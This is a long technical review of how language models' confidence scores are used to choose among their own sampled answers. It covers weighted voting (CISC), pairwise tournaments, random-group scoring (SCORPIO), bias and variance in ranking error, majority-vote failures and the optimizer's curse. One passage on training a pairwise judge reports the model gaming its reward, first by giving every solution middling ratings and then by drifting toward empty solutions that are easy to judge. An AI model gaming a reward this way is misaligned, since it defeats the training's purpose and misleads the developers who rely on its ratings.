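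Each question has three pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in none of these pairs on the easy question and in two on the hard one, so WQD is 2/6, or 0.33, which is worse than guessing. The top-scoring answer is wrong on both questions, although a random pick would be right 75% of the time on the easy one.

AUROC pools all eight answers, which makes 16 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The ten extra pairs compare answers to different questions, and the right answer has the higher score in nine of them, mostly because answers to the easy question have higher scores. The AUROC is therefore 11/16, or 0.69, which makes the scores look moderately useful.

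Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled figure as a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here λ is the share of pairs that come from the same question, which is 6/16 in the example. It shrinks quickly as a test grows. With 100 questions, half like the easy one and half like the hard one, only 300 of 40,000 pairs would come from the same question. If a study scores one answer per question, as the DINCO tests did, λ is zero, so its AUROC can't show whether the scores would pick the right candidate.

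Bulut also rebuilt a published predictor that uses a model's internal signals after the first four tokens of a solution to estimate whether the solution will be right. Its AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across problems but 0.496 within single problems, no better than guessing. On 192,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, an estimate of each problem's difficulty reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the solution. A high pooled AUROC may therefore mean only that a score separates hard problems from easy ones.

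### Weighting votes by confidence

Plain self-consistency gives every sampled answer one vote. *Confidence-informed self-consistency* (CISC), the method that Taubenfeld and colleagues propose, gives more weight to answers that the model rates highly. It has three steps:

1. The model samples several reasoning paths, each a step-by-step solution ending in an answer. A short follow-up prompt then gets a confidence score $c_i$ for each path.
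2. A softmax with temperature $T$ turns the scores into weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}$$

3. The program adds up the weights of the paths that end in the same answer, and returns the answer with the largest total.

The temperature controls how much the scores matter. The ratio of two paths' weights is

$$\frac{w_i}{w_j} = e^{(c_i - c_j)/T}$$

When $T$ is very large, the exponent is close to zero and the ratio is close to 1, so every path has an equal vote and CISC becomes plain self-consistency. When $T$ is close to zero, even a small lead produces a very large ratio, so the highest-scoring path alone decides the result.

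Suppose six paths give a birth year. Three say 1980 with a score of 0.6 each, two say 1982 with 0.8 each, and one says 1990 with 0.9. The total weights are:

| Temperature | 1980 | 1982 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

At a temperature of 0.2, the program returns 1982, which is neither the most frequent answer nor the one with the highest single score.

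A suitable temperature depends on the scale of the scores. If the model rates its paths from 0 to 100 and $T$ is 1, a path that scores five points higher than another gets about 148 times the weight. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that this setting made ten-path votes 1.4% less accurate than plain voting. They therefore fitted $T$ for each model and scoring method on a tenth of the questions.

The right answer can lose a weighted vote even when the scores have perfect within-question discrimination. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes five responses. Four share the same wrong answer and score 1 each, and the fifth is right and scores 2. If each vote is weighted by its raw score, the wrong answer wins by 4 to 2. In CISC, the right answer would win only at temperatures below about 0.72.

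### Which scores improved the vote

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested CISC on nine open models from 2024, with 2 to 123 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH (harder mathematics problems), MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard (a mix of reasoning tasks). Each model produced 30 paths per question, and the researchers repeatedly drew smaller sets from these. They measured how many paths plain voting needed to match the accuracy CISC reached with ten.

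The table shows averages over all models and question sets. ECE and the Brier score are measured after temperature scaling.

| Score | Samples saved | WQD | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written 0 or 1 | 10% | 52.2% | 0.005 | 0.187 |
| Written 0–100 | 30% | 56.1% | 0.046 | 0.173 |
| Probability of the whole response | 31% | 59.0% | 0.090 | 0.192 |
| P(True) | 46% | 62.3% | 0.030 | 0.182 |

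The written 0 or 1 had almost perfect calibration but saved the fewest samples. P(True) came from the same prompt, but used the probability of the token "1" instead of the digit that the model wrote. Two paths with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.70 would both get a written 1, so the written score couldn't be used to choose between them.

Ranking the four methods by WQD gives the same order as ranking them by samples saved, but ranking them by ECE or the Brier score does not. With only four methods, however, a random ranking would match perfectly one time in 24.

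A saving of 46% means that plain voting needed 18.6 paths on average to match CISC with ten. The gain in accuracy was much smaller, at 1.1% in relative terms when both methods used ten paths. Such a small gain can save many paths because accuracy improves slowly as votes are added. Scoring added only about 20 prompt tokens per path in these tests, but it can use many more when a separate model has to read every path. For that setup, *VecCISC* (Petullo, George and colleagues, 2026) clustered the reasoning paths, which reduced total token use by 47% without losing accuracy.

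Returning the single path with the highest P(True) was 4.5% less accurate than plain voting with ten paths. At a WQD of 62.3%, a wrong path scores higher than a right one in more than a third of pairs, so one overrated path among ten can easily get the top score. Voting limits the effect of such a path because a wrong answer usually needs support from several paths to win.

WQD for P(True) also varied widely around the average, from 53.5% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on BIG-Bench Hard to 81.4% for a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model on GSM8K. Larger models weren't consistently better at judging their own paths.

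### Comparison with human ratings

Taubenfeld and colleagues also checked whether the scores reflected the quality of the reasoning. Two doctoral students read 90 responses to MMLU-Pro questions without knowing the model's confidence or the right answers. Most questions were too hard for them to solve, so they looked for signs of poor reasoning, such as missing steps and contradictions.

Each response had either the highest or the lowest confidence of three responses to its question. The students found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of the low-confidence responses and 33% of the high-confidence ones. The low-confidence responses more often reached a result that wasn't among the options (38% against 13%) or left a calculation unfinished (22% against 2%). Weighing several options without settling on one was about equally common in both groups.

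Confidence was ranked within each question, so differences in difficulty between questions are unlikely to explain this result. The scores seem to reflect flaws in particular attempts. However, the sample was small and came only from questions where CISC and plain voting disagreed.

### Scores that work only within a question

The opposite failure is also possible. In this invented example, the scores order the candidates perfectly, but their level means something different for each question:

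| Actor | Top candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Born in 1982 | 1982, 0.40 | 1980, 0.30 |
| Born in 1975 | 1975, 0.95 | 1976, 0.90 |
| Born in 1968 | 1960, 0.70 | 1961, 0.60 |

WQD is 1 because the right year scores higher than the wrong one for the first two actors, and the third has no right candidate to compare. But a system that answers only when the score is above 0.5 would withhold the correct 1982 and return the incorrect 1960. No threshold would accept 1982 and reject 1960, because 1960 has the higher score.

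WQD leaves out questions whose candidates are all wrong, which are the questions a system should decline to answer. If the scores always rank a right candidate first when there is one, every wrong answer the system returns comes from these excluded questions. Even a perfect WQD therefore doesn't measure whether the system can identify when to abstain.

Training can produce scores of this kind. A *reward model* scores responses, and developers often train it on pairs in which people preferred one response to the other. The usual training objective treats the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ as a function of $r(a) - r(b)$, the difference between their scores. *Poolwise* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every score for one prompt leaves these differences unchanged. The objective therefore doesn't determine how scores for different prompts compare. Scores from pairwise comparisons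 of candidates have the same limitation.

Search engines face a similar problem when they rank documents for a query. According to *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022), training on pairs of documents or with a softmax over a list can produce scores whose actual values are arbitrarily bad. Training each score against its own right-or-wrong label avoids this, because the best possible score then corresponds to the probability of being right.

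The softmax in CISC also removes the overall level of the scores. Six paths that all score 0.1 get the same weights as six that all score 0.9, so the weights don't indicate when every path is poor. A system that must also decide when to abstain has to keep the original scores or get a separate one for the chosen answer.

Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, built scores for comparing questions. They showed a model two questions with its answers and asked which one it was more confident it had answered correctly. They then combined many of these choices into scores with methods such as Elo, the rating system used in chess. On five models from 2023 and 2024, these scores were on average better than scores from direct prompting at identifying which answers to withhold. But each question had only one answer, so the scores couldn't help choose among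 candidates.

### Tests on newer models

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, measured AUROC within each problem for five recent open reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They used one set of science problems and three mathematics competitions, which makes 20 combinations of model and problem set:

| Score | Average AUROC | Lowest | Highest |
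|---|---|---|---|
| Written 0–100 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| P(True) | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Prefix consistency | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

On these difficult problems, the written score was barely better than guessing, and P(True) was only slightly better. Iwase and colleagues propose *prefix consistency*, which tests whether the model repeats its answer rather than asking it for a rating. A program cuts off a reasoning path after three quarters of its tokens, has the model write a new ending, and compares the two answers. On the science problems, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 66% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones.

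Zhou and colleagues tested signals from token probabilities on five models, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4. Their main signal was the gap between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely one, averaged over the response. It picked the right answer in 58.3% of pairs from the same question and 80.1% of pairs from different questions. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the second figure, because 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

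Zhou and colleagues also found that the opening of a response contained information about how hard the question was for the model, but hardly any about whether that attempt would succeed. Information about the attempt was concentrated near the end. They therefore used the first 1,000 tokens to decide how many responses to sample, and the last 500 to weight the votes. This method was 79.5% accurate, compared with 78.7% for a plain vote over 256 responses, and generated 82% fewer tokens.

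However, measuring the probability of the final answer may come too late to help pick the right candidate. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 responses to each of 198 graduate-level science questions from Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model without special training for reasoning. Over all questions, right answers were more likely than wrong ones to have a very large probability margin over the next option (82.0% against 76.2%). Among answers to the same question, Bahuguna found no detectable difference between right and wrong ones. Even when a response contradicted the model's most common answer, the model typically gave that response's letter odds of hundreds of millions to one. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning has already settled the answer before the model writes the letter, so the letter's probability mainly shows which answer the reasoning reached.

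A score that better separates right from wrong answers to the same question may also change few final answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared seven kinds of weighted vote with plain voting over eight responses, using eight model configurations and five question sets. None of the 280 combinations showed a statistically significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time.

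This doesn't necessarily contradict the gains from CISC. Althoubi's question sets had 83 to 500 questions each, which makes an improvement of about 1% hard to detect. Taubenfeld and colleagues used about 17,000 questions in total. Althoubi's models also made the same mistake more consistently when they reasoned before answering. When most paths share one wrong answer, small differences in confidence rarely outweigh their votes.

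## How well do models choose among their own answers?

In experiments from 2026, re-ranking a model's own sampled answers usually gave more correct answers than a single attempt. However, the models often failed to choose a correct answer they had already written, and scoring the same candidates many more times didn't solve this.

Suppose a model writes four answers to each of 100 questions. All four are right on 40 questions, all four are wrong on 20, and two of the four are right on the other 40. A random pick is right on 60 questions on average, the same as a single attempt. At least one answer is right on 80 questions, and no method of choosing can do better than that. Researchers call this share *pass@N*, where N is the number of answers per question, so pass@4 here is 80%. Confidence scores can affect the result only on the 40 mixed questions. If choosing by score gives a right answer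 on 30 of them, the total is 70, halfway between 60 and 80.

Choosing by score should also be more accurate than a majority vote, which doesn't need scores. But a vote works only if software can detect when two answers are the same. Two correct computer programs rarely match line by line, so for code the usual alternative to scoring is to keep the first answer.

Current models could still score much higher if they always picked their best answer. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) cites results from Terminal-Bench 4, a test of command-line tasks. On pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 13.0 percentage points higher than with one attempt, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scores 20.9 points higher.

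### A tournament between candidates

A model that rates its answers one at a time often gives many of them the same high rating. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem for which Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions, four of them correct. The model rated each solution separately on a scale of 1 to 10 and gave 12 of them a 10. The solution selected was too slow for large inputs. On another problem, the only correct solution got an 8 and a wrong one got a 10.

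Singh and colleagues argue that ratings have no common scale when a model rates each answer separately. They draw on statistical models of choice, in which comparisons determine how items rank but not their absolute scores. That argument strictly applies only to scores inferred from comparisons, not to ratings a model writes directly, so the tied ratings are the better evidence.

Their method shows the model two candidates at a time and asks for a rating of each. Comparing all pairs of 16 candidates would take 120 calls, so the program runs a tournament with at most 48:

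1. It pairs the candidates at random, then adds comparisons for any candidate that has had too few, against opponents with similar scores so far.
2. It sorts the candidates by score and pairs neighbours that haven't met, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. It repeats this until it has used up its calls.

Pairing closely matched candidates is meant to make each call more informative. If one candidate has won every comparison and another has lost every one, the result of comparing them is easy to predict.

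The program gives more weight to clear wins than to narrow ones. If candidates $i$ and $j$ get ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the weight of their comparison and the final score of $i$ are

$$w_{ij} = \max\Bigl(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9},\, \tau\Bigr), \qquad \mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ wins, 0.5 if it ties and 0 if it loses, and τ is a small minimum weight. Suppose the answer 1980 beats 1990 by 9 to 3 and loses to 1982 by 6 to 7. The win has a weight of 6/9 and the loss 1/9, so the score for 1980 is 6/7, or 0.86. Counting wins alone would give 0.5.

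The table shows how many percentage points the tournament gained over rating each of 16 candidates alone:

| Questions | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 10.0 | 6.7 |

The largest gain is also the least certain, because the HMMT set has only 30 problems, so a 10-point gain is just three problems. The tournament also used more calls than separate rating, but it still did better when Singh and colleagues gave each method 64 calls in total, including those that wrote the solutions. Qwen3-4B then averaged about 45% on the programming tests with the tournament and 33% with separate ratings.

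The advantage also appeared on real software. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, wrote eight fixes for each of 300 reported problems in Python projects. The first fix worked for 26.3% of the problems, the fix rated highest when each was rated separately worked for 28.3%, and the tournament winner worked for 33.3%. The model compared the fixes without running them or seeing the rest of the code.

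Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to compare pairs of solutions while it learned to write programs. In early versions of the training, the model learned to give every solution a middling rating, which is never badly wrong, so the researchers rewarded only ratings close to the correct extreme. The model could also drift into writing empty solutions, which are easy to judge, so they required each pair to include a correct solution. After training, the tournament reached 53.9% on LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 47.4% for a model trained in the same way to rate solutions one at a time.

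The tournament falls further short of the best possible score (pass@N) as the number of candidates grows, though. When Buvanesh and colleagues ran it with GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench v6, the gap widened from about 5 points with 8 candidates to 11 with 128.

### Two parts of the ranking error

To find out why, Buvanesh and colleagues looked at every pair of a wrong and a right answer to the same question. Let $p_{ij}$ be the chance that the scoring procedure gives wrong answer $i$ at least as high a score as right answer $j$. The *ranking error* for the question is the average of these chances over all pairs, where $C^-$ is the set of wrong answers and $C^+$ the set of right ones:

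$$\text{ranking error} = \frac{1}{|C^+|\,|C^-|} \sum_{i \in C^-} \sum_{j \in C^+} p_{ij}$$

It is the counterpart of within-question discrimination, except that a tie counts as a full error instead of half of one.

For each pair, the error has two parts:

$$p = p^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first part is the squared *bias*, which measures how far the procedure is from never misranking the pair. The second is the *variance*, which measures how much the order changes between runs. Variance is zero if the procedure always gives the same order, even a wrong one.

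Consider one pair that a single round of scoring misranks 30% of the time and another that it misranks 70% of the time. Suppose the program runs several independent rounds and uses the order that comes up most often:

| Rounds | First pair misranked | Second pair misranked | Average squared bias | Average variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 10% | 90% | 0.41 | 0.09 |
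| 25 | 2% | 98% | 0.48 | 0.02 |

Repeated scoring nearly always ranks the first pair correctly and the second pair incorrectly. As scoring is repeated, the average error over the two pairs stays at 50%, but its variance almost disappears. A developer who sees only that the rankings have become stable might wrongly conclude that they have become accurate.

In practice, programs usually average the ratings instead of counting rounds, and choose the answer with the higher average. That answer usually wins more rounds too, but a few very high or low ratings can change the result. If most pairs resemble the first one, adding rounds reduces both the total error and the bias until the remaining error comes only from pairs like the second one.

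### Random groups of four

Buvanesh and colleagues propose a method called SCORPIO (Scoring Candidates Over Random Partitions), which replaces the tournament with random groups:

1. The program shuffles the N candidates and splits them into groups of K, usually four.
2. The model sees one group per call, compares the candidates, and rates each from 1 to 10.
3. The program reshuffles and repeats this for M rounds, averages each candidate's ratings, and returns the candidate with the highest average.

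Rating N candidates in groups of K over M rounds takes MN/K calls, so ten rounds with 128 candidates in groups of four take 320. The ratings don't have to sum to a fixed total, so they are easier to compare between groups than normalized scores. Reshuffling the groups ensures that no candidate is rated alongside the same others every time.

One HMMT problem shows how rating solutions in a group can help. The task is to find the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy certain equations, and the answer is 1/576. GPT-OSS-20B wrote 128 solutions, of which 45 gave 1/576 and 67 gave 576, so a majority vote would have been wrong. In the solutions that gave 576, the model assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1, which is not a condition of the problem. When the model rated one of these solutions alone, it gave a 10 in 19 of 20 ratings. When it rated the same solution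 in random groups of four, it gave a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 ratings.

In one of these groups, three solutions gave 576 and one gave 1/576. The model identified the disagreement, checked whether the numbers could be smaller than 1, and scored the three wrong solutions 1 and the right one 10. It therefore can't simply have followed the majority.

### What extra scoring doesn't fix

Buvanesh and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B on HMMT, LiveCodeBench v6 and a set of 100 puzzles, with 128 candidates per question. On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's peak accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than that of the better of the other two methods, separate rating and the tournament. On programming, all three methods peaked at about the same level. SCORPIO could match or exceed the better method's peak with 17–42% less compute, but its accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128.

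After 20 rounds, bias made up 66–87% of the remaining ranking error. Between 10 and 20 rounds, the variance fell by 19–28%, while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. Buvanesh and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that bias would make up 91–99% of the error as the number of rounds kept growing. Even without this extrapolation, the measured shares suggest that further rounds would help little.

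With the same budget, rating candidates in groups of eight gives each one more ratings than smaller groups do, which reduces variance faster. On LiveCodeBench, however, groups of eight had more bias than smaller groups, perhaps because comparing eight programs at once is harder. Rating candidates alone also had more bias than rating them together, so groups of four were a compromise.

The two teams disagree about whether tournaments are worthwhile. Singh and colleagues got 76.3% on LiveCodeBench v6 with their tournament and 72.5% with random pairs, a difference of about five problems out of 131. With the same model and problems, Buvanesh and colleagues found that random pairs gave a similar or lower ranking error than the tournament. The tournament had less bias on this test but more variance, probably because closely matched candidates are hard to tell apart consistently. The two tests differ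 in list size (16 candidates against 128) and in what they measure. Ranking error counts every pair, including pairs far down the list that don't affect which candidate comes first.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, had the same problem. It made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and compared summaries of the attempts four at a time. The success rate of its choices levelled off about 9 points below pass@8, and again the variance kept falling but the bias remained.

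Using another model as the judge reduced the bias. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen3.5-4B's solutions, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on HMMT and from 57.0% to 71.6% on LiveCodeBench. Some of the gain may come from using a more capable judge, since a larger Qwen model also helped. But judges of similar quality can also make different mistakes. Gemma-4-E4B had about as much bias as Qwen3.5-4B on LiveCodeBench, yet the two disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs.

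The model can also score unfinished solutions, so a program can drop weak ones early. Buvanesh and colleagues had the model score its solutions every 2,048 tokens and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter each time. With GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench, this was 10 points more accurate than the best of the other search methods they tried. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, where the model was already right most of the time, the method did no better than one based on token probabilities, which needs no extra calls for scoring.

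### The highest score or the most votes

For short answers, a program can return the most common answer, the answer with the highest score, or the winner of a vote weighted by score. *Confidence-Aware Aggregation for Multimodal Audio Reasoning* (Olvera, Stamatiadis and Richard, 2026) compared all three methods on four models that answer multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. Each response's score was the average log-probability of its tokens, including those in its reasoning.

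One weighted vote, the Borda vote, uses only the order of the scores. With five responses, the highest-scoring one gets five points, the next gets four, and so on. Suppose the top response says 1990, the next two say 1982 and the last two say 1980. Picking the highest-scoring response would return 1990, and a plain vote would tie between 1982 and 1980. The Borda vote returns 1982, with 4 + 3 = 7 points against 5 for 1990 and 3 for 1980. An exponent on the points can bring the result closer to a plain vote or to picking the highest score, depending on its size.

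The table shows how much accuracy rose when the number of responses went from 3 to 16, averaged over the four models:

| Method | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random pick | 1.32 |
| Highest score | 1.11 |
| Plain vote | 2.77 |
| Weighted vote (Log-Sum-Exp) | 3.35 |
| Weighted vote (Borda) | 3.50 |

Extra responses helped no more when picking the highest score than when picking at random. Olvera and colleagues conclude that confidence works better as a weight for voting than as a way to pick a single response. This agrees with Taubenfeld and colleagues' 2025 finding for P(True). Olvera and colleagues tuned the exponent of the Borda vote, but the Log-Sum-Exp vote, which has no setting to tune, gained nearly as much.

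Weighting the votes helped most when the responses disagreed. With 16 responses, a plain vote was about 67% accurate when at least three quarters of them agreed, and weighting made almost no difference. When no answer had half the votes, a plain vote was about 32% accurate and weighting added 2.1 to 2.8 points.

*Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) explains why picking the single response with the highest score can go wrong. Right answers tend to agree, while wrong ones are often scattered, so many errors cancel out in a vote. Picking by highest score loses this benefit and can select a response that was overrated. SCORPIO also picks the response with the highest score, but it averages each score over several comparisons, so a single overly high rating has less effect.

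Written confidence can also be used to weight votes, with mixed results. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled 16 responses from OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks. Weighted votes beat the plain vote, and scores from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal levels. But the plain vote used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, which may explain part of the difference. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026), a panel of different models voted. Weighting their votes by stated confidence gave 73.2% accuracy, no better than the 73.4% of a plain vote. The panel's best model reached 74.4% on its own.

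The training method also affects how much weighted voting helps. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared two methods that gave nearly the same accuracy on a single attempt. Weighted voting helped more consistently after training that rewarded a useful margin in confidence than after ordinary training on right answers. It also helped little after training that penalized squared error in the stated confidence, the kind of reward that Wang, Ma and Liu used.

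Better calibration alone may not improve the weighted vote. In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the 2024 model Qwen2.5-7B and tested them on 500 mathematics problems. The better-calibrated version (ECE of 0.020 against 0.032) was less accurate both on a single attempt (72.7% against 75.1%) and with the weighted vote. Pavlenko and colleagues conclude that once a model is reasonably calibrated, the quality of its samples matters most and confidence mainly breaks ties.

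### Learning to rank the answers

Marina and colleagues trained a small separate program to rank the answers instead of relying on one confidence score. It uses five features of each answer:

- the answer's length
- its number of votes compared with the most popular answer
- how close its meaning is to the average of all the answers
- how well the least relevant step fits the rest of the reasoning
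- how many intermediate steps it shares with other responses that reached the same answer

With 99 responses per question from Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, the ranker was 6.8% more accurate than a plain vote on PopQA (questions about little-known people and things), 8.0% on HotpotQA and 3.6% on mathematics. These gains are relative. A plain vote was right on roughly a third of the PopQA and HotpotQA questions, so the ranker added only two or three percentage points there. The larger benefit was needing fewer responses. On PopQA, the ranker was more accurate with 18 responses than a plain vote was with 99.

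In 99 responses to a PopQA question about who wrote *Intensity*, the model named Stephen King 47 times and Dean Koontz, the right answer, 42 times. King was also closer to the average meaning of all the answers. Frequency and closeness to the average therefore both favour the wrong author, so a ranker can pick Koontz only by combining these two features with the others.

The ranker also needs training questions with known answers, and it did not transfer well to mathematics. Averaged over different numbers of responses, its accuracy on mathematics was 59.8% after training on mathematics, 49.9% after training on HotpotQA, and 52.4% after training on PopQA. With a second model, Olmo-3-7B, the ranker substantially improved performance on mathematics, largely because it detected responses that had stopped before reaching a final answer. Its performance dropped on PopQA, probably because too few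 questions had both right and wrong responses for training.

### When counting votes fails

Voting, like repeated scoring, magnifies whatever a model does most often. If a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote over enough samples is almost always wrong.

Bahuguna measured how often voting lowers the chance of a right answer on GPQA Diamond, the same 198 science questions as before. A vote over 64 samples did so on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama 3 8B, another small model from 2024. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were larger than the losses. For Qwen, voting lowered the chance of a right answer by 47 percentage points on the worst question and raised it by 66 on the best.

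A large majority isn't a reliable sign that the vote is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate overall, though its samples agreed less often. With a prompt to reason step by step, its error rate at the same 80% threshold was 28%.

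Part of this agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same under every order for only 56% of them. The answer key may also have been wrong for some questions, which would make the model look worse than it was.

Newer models showed a similar pattern in a smaller check with ten samples per question. On 88% of the questions, at least eight of Claude Opus 4.7's ten samples agreed, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the answers with this much agreement were wrong. Bahuguna also cites a test by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. When the researchers reworded the questions without changing their meaning, 60% of the errors were answers that the models gave at least 80% of the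 time.

Asking a second company's model doesn't fully solve the problem either. Ding found 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, and the models chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Unrelated errors would have matched on about five (38%).

Agreement is still useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In Ding's simulation, a program that stopped once the answers had settled used 60% fewer samples than one that always took 50, with the same error rate.

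### When re-ranking beats the first answer

Re-ranking helps most when the model is right on some attempts and wrong on others. With GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench v6, Singh and colleagues found that the tournament raised accuracy on hard problems from 40.2% for a single attempt to 63.9%, and added 15.4 percentage points on medium problems. On easy problems, a single attempt was already right 99.3% of the time, so re-ranking had little room to help and might have replaced right answers with wrong ones.

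Evidence suggests that models choose better among programs and other long answers when they compare candidates in pairs or small groups than when they rate each one alone. For short answers that a program can match to each other, a vote weighted by confidence is usually safer than picking the candidate with the highest score, but it may not beat a plain vote when the confidence scores are poor.

No method of choosing helps when every candidate is wrong. If the model consistently prefers a particular wrong answer, more samples and more rounds of scoring make the program more likely to return it. A different judge can help if it doesn't make the same mistake. For code, running tests on the candidates would provide evidence that doesn't depend on any model's judgment.

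## Can the winner's score serve as the overall confidence?

A program that re-ranks candidates could report the winner's score as its overall confidence, for example 50% if 1980 wins with a score of 0.50. That number tends to be too high because the program picks the candidate with the highest score, and the highest score on a list is often high partly because of error. It can also be too low. A developer can correct it using a few hundred questions with known answers, as long as the program chooses among candidates on those questions exactly as it will in actual use.

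### Why the highest score tends to be too high

Suppose a model scores five candidate years, each with a 0.20 chance of being correct. Each score is that chance plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10. The program returns the year with the highest score.

The largest of five such errors averages 1.16 standard deviations, so the winning score averages 0.20 + 1.16 × 0.10, or about 0.32. The winner is still right only 20% of the time, because the errors are unrelated to which year is right.

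James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect as the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper on decision analysis, where the scores are estimates of how much each option is worth. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures for lists of different lengths. Applied to the birth years, they give:

| Candidates | Average error of the top score, in standard deviations | Average winning score | Winner is right |
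|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 20% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.32 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.35 | 20% |

The essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook figure of about two standard deviations for 30 options. The winning score would then average 0.40, twice the true chance. Adding equally good candidates raises the reported confidence without improving the answer.

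The bias doesn't depend on the errors being normal. Let $v_i$ be candidate $i$'s true chance of being right and $V_i$ its score, and assume that each score equals the true chance on average. If $w$ is the candidate with the highest score and $b$ the one with the highest true chance, then

$$V_w - v_w \;\ge\; V_w - v_b \;\ge\; V_b - v_b$$

The first step holds because $v_b$ is at least as large as $v_w$, and the second because $V_w$ is at least as large as $V_b$. The last term averages zero, so on average the winner's score is either too high or correct.

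Real differences between the candidates reduce the bias. If three years have true chances of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, with the same errors as before, the program picks the best year 73% of the time and the winning score is too high by 0.054 on average. The figures in Smith and Winkler's original paper imply an excess of only 0.022. In a 2007 correction, they attributed the low figures to a mistake in their simulation and reported that the bias shrinks more slowly than they had first thought.

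The selection bias is also smaller when all the candidates share errors. If a model overrates every candidate year by the same amount, picking the top one adds no further error. But the winner's score still includes the shared error, such as the suggestibility that DINCO tries to correct.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the bias when a program keeps the best-measured of several proposed changes. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores, $h^2$ the share of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates, and $\kappa_N$ the average of the highest of $N$ standard normal draws, which is 1.16 for five. Apart from a term that averages zero on fresh data,

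$$\text{average excess} = (1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_N$$

In the five-year example, $h^2$ is 0 and the excess is 0.116. If the true chances also had a standard deviation of 0.10, $h^2$ would be 0.5, σ would be 0.14, and the excess would be about 0.08.

To correct for this, Smith and Winkler combine each score with prior knowledge using Bayes' rule. If the errors are normal, this moves each score towards the average, leaving only a share $h^2$ of its original distance. All five years would then get 0.20. The correction can also change which candidate wins if some scores are more precise than others. Suppose the average is 0.20, one year has a precise score of 0.50 ($h^2$ of 0.9) and another has a noisy score of 0.60 ($h^2$ of 0.5). The corrected scores are 0.47 and 0.40, so the first year now wins.

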